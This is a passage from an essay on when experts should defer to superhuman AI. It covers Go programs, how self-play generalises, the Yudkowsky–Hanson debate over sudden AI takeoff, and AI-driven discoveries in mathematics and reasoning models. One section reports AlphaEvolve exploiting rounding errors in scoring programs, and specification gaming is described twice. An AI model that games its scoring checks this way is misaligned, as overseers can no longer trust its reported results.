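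An expert deciding whether to defer to the program needs to know how often objections like theirs turn out to be right. For most purposes, they don't need to know whether the program is efficient. A commenter replying on the Arbital page concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires.

### How much an objection is worth

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 2% of a program's moves are errors, and that an expert objects to 60% of the errors and to 5% of the sound moves. In 1,000 moves there are 20 errors, and the expert objects to 12 of them. The expert also objects to 49 of the 980 sound moves. The chance that a move is an error, given that the expert objects to it, is

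P(error | objection) = (0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.012 / 0.061 ≈ 20%

This expert is twelve times as likely to object to an error as to a sound move. Even so, four out of five of the expert's objections are wrong, because the program makes so few errors.

Now take a kind of position in which half the program's moves are errors, and leave the expert's abilities unchanged:

P(error | objection) = (0.50 × 0.60) / (0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.05) = 0.30 / 0.325 ≈ 92%

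The same expert should now trust the same kind of objection. With these abilities, an objection is more likely right than wrong whenever more than one in thirteen (about 8%) of the program's moves are errors.

The expert may also get worse at spotting errors as the program improves, because the errors that remain are likely to be ones that people find hard to see. If the expert in the first case catches only 10% of errors, an objection is right only about 4% of the time. If the expert objects to errors no more often than to sound moves, an objection carries no information, and the chance of an error stays at 2%. Yudkowsky's rule fits this last case, in which the expert cannot pick out the program's mistakes.

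Even the weak objection in the first case raises the chance of an error from 2% to 20%, which is a good reason to search the position for longer before playing the move. Whether the expert should overrule the program depends on how much each kind of mistake reduces the chance of winning. Suppose correcting an error saves ten percentage points of winning chance and replacing a sound move loses one. Over the 1,000 moves, an expert who acts on every objection gains 120 points and loses 49. This assumes the expert replaces bad moves with good ones, which may be optimistic.

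In Go, a top professional who wrongly overrules a stronger program often loses little by it. Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that Shin Jin-seo lost the first game of his 2026 series against KataGo and won the next two. Shin had two handicap stones, worth roughly 18 points. If that handicap makes the players about equal, and each makes about 100 moves per game, Shin's moves lose less than a fifth of a point each on average compared with KataGo's. Three games are a small sample, and the moves a player objects to aren't average moves. But failing to save a ring of stones can lose the whole game, so an expert who knows about rings can sensibly overrule the program about them and follow it elsewhere.

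### When a track record is enough

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked a similar question about human experts in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A layperson who hears two experts contradict each other usually can't judge the matter directly. Goldman describes five kinds of evidence the layperson can use: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these. A layperson who can't follow the astronomy behind a predicted eclipse can still see whether it happens.

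Go programs have track records of this sort, because anyone who knows the rules can check who won. The other evidence is weaker, because a program gives a win rate with no argument behind it, and agreement between programs that learned by similar methods adds less support than it seems to. Goldman likewise argues that a person who would have repeated a leader's opinion whether or not it was true adds no support to it.

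Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argued in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems can't be experts, because expertise requires understanding, which these systems lack. They also argued that a person who uses such a system well can form a joint expert with it. The lack of understanding matters if we want an explanation, or a warning that the system has reached the limits of its competence. But an expert who only wants to know which move wins doesn't need the program to understand Go. The program's results can be reason enough to rely on it, just as people rely on a thermometer because its readings have been right.

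The record has to cover the case at hand, though. AlphaGo Master's 60 straight online wins against professionals are strong evidence about games of that kind, because a program that lost 5% of such games would win 60 in a row less than 5% of the time. The record is much weaker evidence about games against an opponent who has studied the program's weaknesses, since none of the 60 games tested that. A program can also win despite several inferior moves, so the record is better evidence that the program will win from a given position than that a particular move is the best one.

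An objector can always claim that the present position is an exception. The claim deserves weight if the objector can describe the exceptional kind of position in advance and show from finished games that the program plays it badly. Players can do this for the ring. The commentators who doubted move 37 had a rule about the fifth line, but they had no record of strong programs losing after breaking it.

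An expert should therefore defer to the program when results that don't depend on its own evaluations show that it does better in similar positions, and the expert has no tested reason to treat this position differently. Without such results, the program's confidence is a weak reason to defer.

### Means and goals

Premise 1 of the argument requires the program and the expert to have the same goal, and Arbital's definition measures success by the agent's own preferences. If AlphaGo can choose between an 80% chance of winning by 20 points and a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half, it takes the second. An expert who complains that this move gives away points may be right, but the move is still correct for a program whose only goal is to win. A player who cares about the margin should play differently, and AlphaGo's record is no reason for that player to care less about it.

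The same is true when designers give a program a measure that doesn't capture what they wanted. This leads to specification gaming, in which the program scores well without doing what the designers intended, so a high score is no evidence that they chose the right measure.

An expert can agree that a program's strategy gets better results on average and still choose not to use it. Diplomacy is a board game about alliances between European powers before the First World War, and Meta's program Diplodocus plays a version in which players may not talk to each other. As Germany, traditionally a land power, it builds a navy early and leaves its western border weak, risking an attack from France. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that this worked extremely well, and that experienced players, himself included, could probably improve their average results by copying it.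 He still doesn't play the full opening, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. Diplodocus's results are good evidence about what raises the average, but Zijlstra also wants to avoid disasters, and he can decide for himself how much that matters.

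## Whether the result extends beyond Go

Deferring to a Go program makes sense because anyone can check its results. Whether similar programs will appear in other fields depends on how much of AlphaGo Zero's success came from the nature of Go and from what its designers built into it.

### What the designers supplied

Silver and colleagues list the Go knowledge that someone would have to replace before AlphaGo Zero could learn a different game. The most important item is the rules, which the search uses to work out the exact position after each simulated move, find the legal moves there and detect the end of a game. The search therefore always gets the correct position for a sequence of moves, although the program can misjudge how good that position is.

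The designers also had to choose a scoring method that works for very bad players. Games between beginners may stop before the borders between territories are settled, and the scoring that people use isn't well defined for such games. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a formal method that gives every final position a result.

Other choices had little to do with Go. The team based the network on designs that worked well in image recognition. It tuned the search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run. The 40-day run started with random network parameters, but its search settings had been retuned using the network from the three-day run, which had already produced a superhuman player.

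Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the paper's claim that the program started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. Marcus, a psychologist, describes the abilities of any person or machine as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing the world, *k* for built-in knowledge, and *e* for experience. A blank slate would have no *r* or *k*, and only a minimal *a*. AlphaGo Zero started with a tree search, a network matched to the board's grid, and the rules of Go. The formula can't be used to calculate anything, but it is a useful reminder that doing without human games reduces only one kind of human contribution.

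Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari video games from the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. That system wasn't given the games' rules and had no tree search. Marcus assumes that it would have failed at Go, and concludes that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its extra built-in structure. He suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go and didn't report the failure, but he offers no evidence.

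He is right about the phrase "tabula rasa", and the paper's own list supports him. But this doesn't undermine the claim about human expertise. A tree search and a grid don't specify which corner sequences are good, so AlphaGo Zero had to learn that for itself.

His objection about scope is more serious. He thinks AlphaZero's mechanisms may well be enough for other two-player games that, like Go, are zero-sum and have no chance or hidden information, but may not be enough for Civilization, which requires trade-offs under uncertainty, or Diplomacy, which requires coalitions. He also expected that a system able to play both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's systems had.

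### Search without the rules

DeepMind tested something close to that prediction nearly two years later. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, presented MuZero, which searches as AlphaZero does but has to learn what its moves lead to. Its network has three parts:

s⁰ = h(observations)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

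The function h turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, s⁰, called the hidden state. The function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action a, and returns a predicted reward r and the next hidden state. The function f gives a policy p and a value v for any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a position. The search can therefore look many moves ahead by applying g repeatedly, without consulting the rules.

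To train the network, MuZero starts at a point in a game it has played and runs g through the next five actions. At each step, training brings the policy closer to the action probabilities the search produced at that point in the game, the reward closer to the one the program received, and the value closer to the later result. The hidden state only has to contain what the network needs to predict these three quantities, so it doesn't have to resemble a Go board.

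MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero at Go, and its model still worked well in searches about a hundred times longer than those used in training. In 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where human testers score 100%, and it beat the best earlier system in 42 of the games.

MuZero's results count against Marcus's expectation, because one algorithm handled both board games and Atari with less built-in knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero had. But MuZero kept the tree search and the convolutional network, which Marcus considers the most important built-in parts. The team also gave it different settings, such as 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

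Outside its search, MuZero still depended on a program that applied the rules. The program supplied the legal moves in the current position, carried out the chosen move and determined the winner. MuZero therefore shows that a system can plan without an exact simulator, but not that it can learn without an environment in which to play millions of games. Schrittwieser and colleagues left games of chance to future work, and their method did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

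### Go knowledge put back in

KataGo's developer, by contrast, gave the program some knowledge of Go. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) explains that KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games. But its network receives some facts about the position that AlphaGo Zero had to work out, including how many liberties (adjacent empty points) each group has and which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder. AlphaGo Zero took surprisingly long to learn ladders, which human players learn as beginners.

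KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. This helps, Wu suggests, because a record of who owned each point shows directly where the program went wrong. If it lost because it misjudged one corner, the network would need many games to learn that from the result alone.

Wu removed the improvements one at a time, in training runs of about two days, to measure what each contributed. The table shows how much more training KataGo needed to reach the same strength without each one.

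| Improvement removed | Specific to Go? | Training needed, compared with the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and score | Yes | 1.65 times |
| Network layers that combine information from the whole board | No | 1.60 times |
| Liberties, ladders and other Go features | Yes | 1.55 times |
| Mixing long and short searches | No | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 times |
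| Forcing some unusual moves into the search, then removing wasted tries from the training target | No | 1.25 times |

Multiplying the individual reductions in computing gives a factor of about 2.6 for the Go-specific improvements and about 3.6 for the general ones. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, using the equivalent of about 1.4 years of computing on a single graphics processor, whereas ELF OpenGo had used about 74. Some of that fiftyfold reduction came from differences that Wu couldn't measure separately.

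Human knowledge of Go thus reduced the computing needed for training, but it was not necessary for superhuman play. Wu used that knowledge to tell the network what to pay attention to, not which moves to play. More computing still mattered afterwards, since Wang and colleagues report that later KataGo networks took over 15,000 GPU-days to train, about thirty times as many as the first strong version.

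Wu trained a single KataGo network on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19 and under several versions of the rules. This also addresses one of Marcus's smaller complaints, that AlphaGo Zero might need retraining from scratch for a board of a different size.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on accumulated knowledge

AlphaGo Zero revived a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how sudden the arrival of powerful AI might be. Yudkowsky thinks a single system could improve so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world, a scenario the two call "foom". Hanson expects progress to come from many firms, each adding specialised tools and knowledge.

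In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky takes the 2017 result as evidence for his side of a debate with Hanson. As Yudkowsky understands him, Hanson thinks AI can't advance rapidly in many fields at once because each field depends on knowledge that people have built up slowly. But AlphaGo Zero was stronger and simpler than its predecessors, even though it did without centuries of human Go knowledge. It also came from a single laboratory, and Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years.

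Yudkowsky concedes that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can learn everything it needs by playing itself. A defender of Hanson's view could say that the wider world contains many facts that even a very fast AI would find hard to learn. Yudkowsky wants defenders to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it, such as AI systems that quickly absorb what people learned over centuries.

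Hanson replied that computer science already has many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as sorting programs and linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero is one more. Most practical problems still require complicated combinations of tools, and he expects the same of any system able to do most of the work in an economy. He thinks the best evidence is how complex a system turns out to be when it is both strong and broad, and the human brain may be one example.

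In an earlier post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson had said he would change his mind if shown a data set of software projects in which some group of AI programs stood out for its economic scope, its generality and the size of its individual advances. A Go program wouldn't stand out much, because its abilities are about as broad as those of an ordinary software product.

The result is strong evidence against the claim that every difficult skill depends on inherited human knowledge. It is much weaker evidence against Hanson's view, which, like Yudkowsky's, allows for simple programs that excel at one task. Yudkowsky's point about speed is harder for Hanson to dismiss, but it concerns a single game.

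Yudkowsky also compares three days of machine learning with centuries of human learning, but the comparison looks different when measured in games. Silver and colleagues write that humanity's Go knowledge came from millions of games, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its three-day run. The human figure is rough and may well be far too low, but the comparison suggests that AlphaGo Zero's great advantage was how quickly it could play, not how much it learned from each game. A person playing one game a day would need more than 13,000 years to play 4.9 million. A fast computer doesn't have this advantage in fields where every attempt takes a month.

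### The Bitter Lesson and the Era of Experience

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers keep repeating one mistake. They build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but then progress levels off and a method that uses far more computing overtakes theirs. Because computing keeps getting cheaper, Sutton thinks the methods that are most successful in the long run are those that keep improving with more of it, and he names two, search and learning.

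The examples in Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" extend beyond Go. The program that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs containing expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features people had chosen.

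The speech and vision examples support a different conclusion from the one AlphaGo Zero supports. Those systems discarded rules that experts had written, but they learned from huge training sets, and speech recognisers need recordings of people talking. Sutton's history is therefore evidence against building human theories into a program, but not evidence that a program can do without human examples.

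KataGo fits part of Sutton's account. Its Go-specific features helped within two days of training, as he would predict, but Wu's runs were too short to show whether such features eventually hold a program back. Sutton also says that knowledge and computing needn't conflict but tend to in practice. In KataGo, they worked well together.

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that scale and general methods keep winning, but asks what range of problems this applies to. The question matters because Sutton's argument depends on the falling cost of computing. In Go, cheaper computing lets a program play more games and search longer, but it does not provide more patients for a medical study.

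In 2025 Sutton and AlphaGo's David Silver applied similar reasoning to today's AI in the paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They write in its opening, reproduced by Antonelli (2025), in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that large language models are remarkably general, with one model able to write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents. They attribute this to training on massive amounts of human data, and then on expert examples and human preferences.

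Language models matter for the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. They absorb in one training run much of what people took centuries to write down, which is the kind of evidence Yudkowsky said to watch for. A single model's wide range also fits poorly with Hanson's expectation that breadth requires many separate parts. But these models became general by learning from accumulated human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero discarded.

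Silver and Sutton think the next systems will rely less on human data. According to VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*, they expect AI agents to improve by interacting with the world and gathering their own data. *DeepMind built an AI that invents*, a post by onepercentrule, quotes their prediction that agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from experience. The same post reports that DeepMind used reinforcement learning to discover a new reinforcement learning algorithm that outperformed human-designed ones. If so, the method works on a new kind of problem, but one where a computer can still test each candidate algorithm by training an agent with it and recording the score.

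Sans, in *Entry #3*, replies that the paper dismisses profound difficulties and promotes a misleading account of progress in AI. The charge is too general to settle. Silver and Sutton are surely right that a system which learns from consequences can go beyond its teachers, since AlphaGo Zero did. Whether agents can do this in a given field depends on what they can try there and how clearly they can see the consequences.

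### What the result relied on

Go provides an exact model of what each move does, trials that use almost no resources, an indisputable result, and, through self-play, an opponent that is always about as strong as the learner. Other fields may have only some of these, and what goes wrong depends on which one is missing.

Chess gives search an exact model, since the rules determine every position. Without a good model, search compares futures that won't happen. Small errors add up. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 50 steps of a sequence right only about 61% of the time. Choosing the plan that looks best adds to the problem, since it may look best only because the model overestimates it.

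A learned model can be good enough for search, as MuZero's was in Go. In Atari, however, searching further helped only slightly, and the benefit stopped growing at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate in Atari. Business negotiation is harder still to model, because no rules determine how the other side will respond to an offer.

Trials have to be quick and easy to repeat because the method learns from an enormous number of failures. MuZero used 20 billion frames of each Atari game. At 60 frames per second, that is more than ten years of continuous play, but computers completed it in 12 hours. A second version searched positions from old games again with its latest network, so it needed only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. However, its median human-normalized score was 731%, compared with 2,041% for the first version.

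Cancer treatment doesn't meet this condition. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however fast the computers are, and failed treatments harm patients. Researchers could simulate the trial instead, but they would need an accurate model of the disease.

A disputable outcome causes a different problem, which more trials can't solve. Suppose that a judge rates each piece of work, and that the rating y is the sum of the work's true quality q and the judge's bias b:

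y = q + b

A network trained on a judge's ratings learns to predict those ratings, and a search guided by it looks for the work with the highest predicted rating. Suppose a sound history essay has a quality of 7 and is rated 7, while a weaker essay has a quality of 5 but gains 3 points for its confident style. The system will rank the weaker essay higher, by 8 to 7. Training on another million rated essays would only make it predict the judge's biased ratings more accurately. In Go, the result of a game has no such bias, so finished games can correct the network's predictions. Formal mathematical proofs can also be assessed without this bias, because a program can check them, but the quality of a history essay cannot.

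The opponent matters because a result that the learner could have predicted teaches it very little. If p is the chance of winning, the average information in one result, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result of an even game gives the learner one bit of information, while the result of a game it has a 1% or a 99% chance of winning gives about 0.08 bits. In chess, as in Go, self-play keeps the games close to even at every level of skill. A robot that earns a reward only for assembling a complete engine has no evenly matched opponent. At first it will fail every time and learn nothing from the results.

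When a task has no opponent, designers can sometimes reward partial progress instead. Many Atari games have no second player, but they give points along the way, so even a beginner can tell a better attempt from a worse one. An engineer could likewise reward an assembly robot for each part it fits, but would have to decide which partial successes count.

A program also learns less from self-play when winning requires cooperation. Copies of one program may work well together because they share habits, so self-play is poor preparation for forming an alliance with a human in Diplomacy. Even in a two-player game, self-play can fail to expose a weakness that the copies share, as happened with the Go program KataGo.

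### Hidden information and a smaller budget

Silver and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their approach applied most directly to games with no hidden information. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, most of the board is hidden. Two players move at the same time, expanding their armies across a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and the first to capture the other's base, the "general", wins. Each player sees only their own cells and the cells next to them, along with a scoreboard of each side's total land and army.

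Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Generals.io agent in seven days on four graphics processors. It learned without human examples, and its only reward was for winning or losing. The agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the game's public server, where it won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games.

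The agent beat one player 189–67, a lead of about 180 points by the Elo formula. This is a much smaller margin than in Go, where AlphaGo Master beat professionals 60–0. The agent still counts as superhuman, although its opponent won about a quarter of their games. The published games are all ordinary ones, so they can't show how the agent would do against a program trained specifically to beat it.

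The agent doesn't use tree search. It learns by raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and in play it chooses directly from its network's probabilities. The result therefore extends what self-play can do, but not what it can do combined with search. Search would be harder in this game than in Go because a player doesn't know the true position to search from.

The network seems to have learned to estimate what it can't see. Straka and colleagues examined one of its attention heads, a component that gives more weight to some parts of the board than to others. After the two armies had met but before the enemy base was visible, this component focused on the correct 3 by 3 block of cells 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. The researchers note that this doesn't prove the agent uses the information to choose its moves.

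Straka and Schmid's earlier agent had learned from expert games, received extra rewards chosen by its designers, and trained against several versions of itself. It reached only the top 25 on the server, and the new agent beat it 22–1. As with AlphaGo Zero, dropping the human examples coincided with a large gain, but the comparison was not controlled, since the new agent also had a far faster simulator. In a shorter experiment, agents given extra rewards led by 150 Elo points after one day of training and by 90 after two.

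The simulator reproduces the game's rules exactly and can run 42.8 million turns per second on one graphics processor. An average self-play game lasts about 730 turns, so the simulator can run more than 50,000 games a second, not counting the time the network needs to choose its moves. When the researchers replayed 10,000 games from the server in the simulator, every cell matched on every turn.

Self-play alone wasn't enough to start the agent's learning. Two random players on a full-size map rarely find each other's base, so almost no games produce a winner to learn from. Straka and colleagues first placed the bases 2 to 6 cells apart and increased the distance in stages, up to 28 cells. The agent advanced once it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random.

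The Generals.io agent shows that self-play can reach superhuman strength despite hidden information and simultaneous moves, on a budget that a university can afford. Training still relied on an exact, very fast simulator and a game with an indisputable winner. The simulator supports team games and free-for-alls, but the researchers trained their agent only for two-player games.

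## Evidence from mathematics, programming and research

A computer can check much of the work in mathematics and programming, although neither has an opponent to beat. It can run a program and time it, or check a proof written in Lean, a programming language in which each step of an argument must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. AI systems have made discoveries in both fields, but most of these systems, unlike AlphaGo Zero, first learned from people.

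The table compares the main cases. "Yes" in the last column means the system produced a correct result that experts did not already have.

| System and task | Learned from human examples? | What checked its output | Went beyond what experts knew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor, 2022: multiplying matrices | No | Exact arithmetic | Yes |
| AlphaDev, 2023: sorting short lists | No | Test runs and timing | Yes, by a few instructions |
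| AlphaProof, 2024: competition problems | Yes, text and proofs | Lean | No, the problems had known solutions |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025: writing programs | Yes, through its language models | A scoring program for each task | Yes, on a minority of problems |
| Absolute Zero, 2025: reasoning about code | Yes, but no human-written problems after its first training | Running the code | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: Erdős problems | Yes | Lean | Yes, on 5 of 68 |
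| OpenAI's unreleased model, autumn 2026: open problems | Yes | Lean, for some of the results | Yes for many checked results, uncertain for the rest |
| Claude and Levent Alpöge, November 2026: Riemann hypothesis | Yes, and a person chose the approach | Lean | Yes |
| Research agents, July 2026: unpublished AI research | Yes | The opinion of the original authors | No, in the authors' opinion |

Only AlphaTensor and AlphaDev worked without human examples, and each could handle just one narrow kind of task. The later systems are more general, and all build on models trained on human text.

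### Searching for faster programs

DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each of the n² entries in the product of two n by n matrices is a sum of n products, so the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, or eight for 2 by 2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven.

The trick is to replace multiplications with additions. Suppose we need ac, bd and the sum ad + bc. Computing them directly takes four multiplications. But we can compute ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d), and subtract the first two from the third to get ad + bc, which takes only three. Strassen found a similar saving for matrices. The saving compounds in large matrices because each entry can itself be a block of numbers, and the same method can be used to multiply the blocks. If a method multiplies k by k matrices with m multiplications, applying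 it repeatedly to n by n matrices takes about n^(log_k m). Strassen's exponent is log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Faster Matrix Multiplication Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning*, turned the problem into a game for one player and trained a program based on AlphaZero to play it. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers, T, which records which products of entries belong in which part of the answer. On each move, the program chooses three lists of numbers and subtracts their combined product from the array:

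T ← T − u ⊗ v ⊗ w

Each move corresponds to one multiplication. The list u determines which entries of the first matrix to add up, v does the same for the second matrix, and w determines where the product goes in the answer. Once T contains only zeros, the moves form a correct algorithm. The program searches for the shortest such sequence of moves, since fewer moves mean fewer multiplications.

AlphaTensor trained on its own games and on artificial problems built from random moves. Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a way to do it with 47 in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Soon afterwards, two mathematicians removed one multiplication from another of AlphaTensor's algorithms.

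AlphaDev used a similar method to write very short sorting routines in a computer's basic instructions. *Faster Sorting Algorithms Discovered Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how it shortened a routine for sorting three numbers. At one point in the routine, B is already no larger than C. The standard version then computed the smallest of A, B and C, but AlphaDev's computed only the smaller of A and B, which gives the same answer. This cut the routine from 18 instructions to 17. Engineers added AlphaDev's routines to a widely used C++ library, where they sped up sorting by as much as 70% for very short lists but only about 1.7% for long ones.

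*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works on any task for which someone can write a scoring program. Language models propose changes to a program, the scoring program tests each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further proposals. On more than 50 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the result that Google DeepMind compares to move 37.

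AlphaEvolve searches, but unlike AlphaGo Zero, it doesn't train its models on what it finds. Some successors add that training. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), for example, trains a language model on a single problem while the model is trying to solve it.

The scoring program has to be right, though. When Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems for *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), it sometimes exploited flaws in their scoring programs, such as rounding errors, instead of finding better mathematics. This is specification gaming, and the researchers had to fix the scoring programs before they could trust the results.

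### A discovery that contradicted the experts

AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve improved methods for multiplying small matrices. Mathematicians also want to know how slowly the number of operations can grow with n when multiplying very large n × n matrices. They write ω for the lowest exponent of n that any method can approach. By 2024 they knew that ω was at least 2, because the product has n² entries to compute, and at most about 2.371.

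Many experts expected the true value to be 2. The theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues often told him they were extremely confident of this, although he knew of no strong argument either way.

In October 2026, OpenAI published a manuscript by an unreleased model that lowered the upper limit on ω to 9/4, or 2.25. In November it published a second one, which argued that no method can do better. If both are right, ω is exactly 9/4, not the value that had been expected. Aaronson found the second result much more surprising, because he had thought that proving any lower limit above 2 might be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

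The proof works by contradiction, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). It relies on a different task, checking several separate lists to make sure none contains the same item twice. Mathematicians already had a lower limit on how much computation this takes. The manuscript shows that a matrix multiplication method with an exponent below 9/4 could be used to do the checking with less computation than that limit allows, so no such method can exist. The connection between the two tasks was new.

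More precisely, the manuscript claims that multiplying two n by n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. For n = 10,000, this is 500 million.

The manuscript's main claim goes slightly further than its Lean proof, which covers only methods without division. Strassen showed that division gives little or no advantage in problems of this kind, so the difference probably doesn't affect the exponent. When OpenAI published the lower limit, nobody had announced an independent review by experts. The result won't make today's computers faster, because it describes how the work grows as matrices become extremely large.

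### Formal proof

AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's approach to Lean. Each move is a step in a proof, and Lean checks whether it is valid. AlphaProof first learned from code and mathematical text, then from proofs that people had written in Lean (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*). A language model translated about a million problems written by people into some 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof practised by trying to prove or disprove them.

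Many of these translations changed the original problem, but this did little harm to training. A mistranslated problem is usually still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the proof either way.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind program solved the geometry problem, and together they scored enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took days, whereas contestants have nine hours in total.

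Lean proofs have since become far longer. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's Claude finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after working largely on its own for 11 days. Andrew Wiles had completed the original proof in the 1990s, so this work involved translation and checking and produced no new theorem.

### What reinforcement learning adds to language models

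Developers first train a language model to predict human text, which produces a base model. They can then train it on questions with checkable answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how software compares the model's mathematical answers with known solutions, or runs its programs on tests. This training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. The model starts from human examples, as AlphaGo Lee did, so its training resembles AlphaGo Lee's more than AlphaGo Zero's.

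In one common version, the model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer i gets a reward r_i, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training then computes

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question.

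This raises the question of whether the training creates new ability or only makes the base model's best answers more common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance of solving the problem within k attempts is

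pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With one attempt, the trained models did better. With a few hundred, the base models usually caught up and often overtook them.

To see how this can happen, suppose a base model has a 30% chance of solving one problem and a 2% chance of solving another. Training raises the first chance to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied mostly made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and made its answers less varied.

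Two replies dispute this. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that a base model can reach the right number through bad reasoning if it gets hundreds of guesses. When they counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was also sound, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models. But they used another language model to judge the reasoning. Yue and colleagues had also found the same pattern in programming, where lucky guesses are rare.

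Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that earlier experiments stopped too soon. They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems, and it learned to solve some tasks that the base model failed on every attempt. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps to explain the disagreement. In controlled experiments with artificial problems, reinforcement learning added new ability when the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably solve, but little when they were easy or far too hard.

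The distinction between new ability and ability drawn out of the base model also becomes less useful as problems get longer. Suppose a proof takes 50 independent steps, and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It would complete the whole proof about once in 55 million attempts. Training that only raises the success rate per step to 95% would make it succeed about once in 13 attempts. The base model could already produce the proof in principle, but it would succeed too rarely for anyone to observe it.

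Dharna and colleagues argue that systems trained on rewards can produce new knowledge. Their clearest examples are game programs, which don't show how much reinforcement learning adds to a language model. The 2026 proofs show that some language models can go beyond what experts knew, but outsiders can't tell how much of this comes from reinforcement learning because they can't test the companies' base models on the same problems.

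### Training without human-written problems

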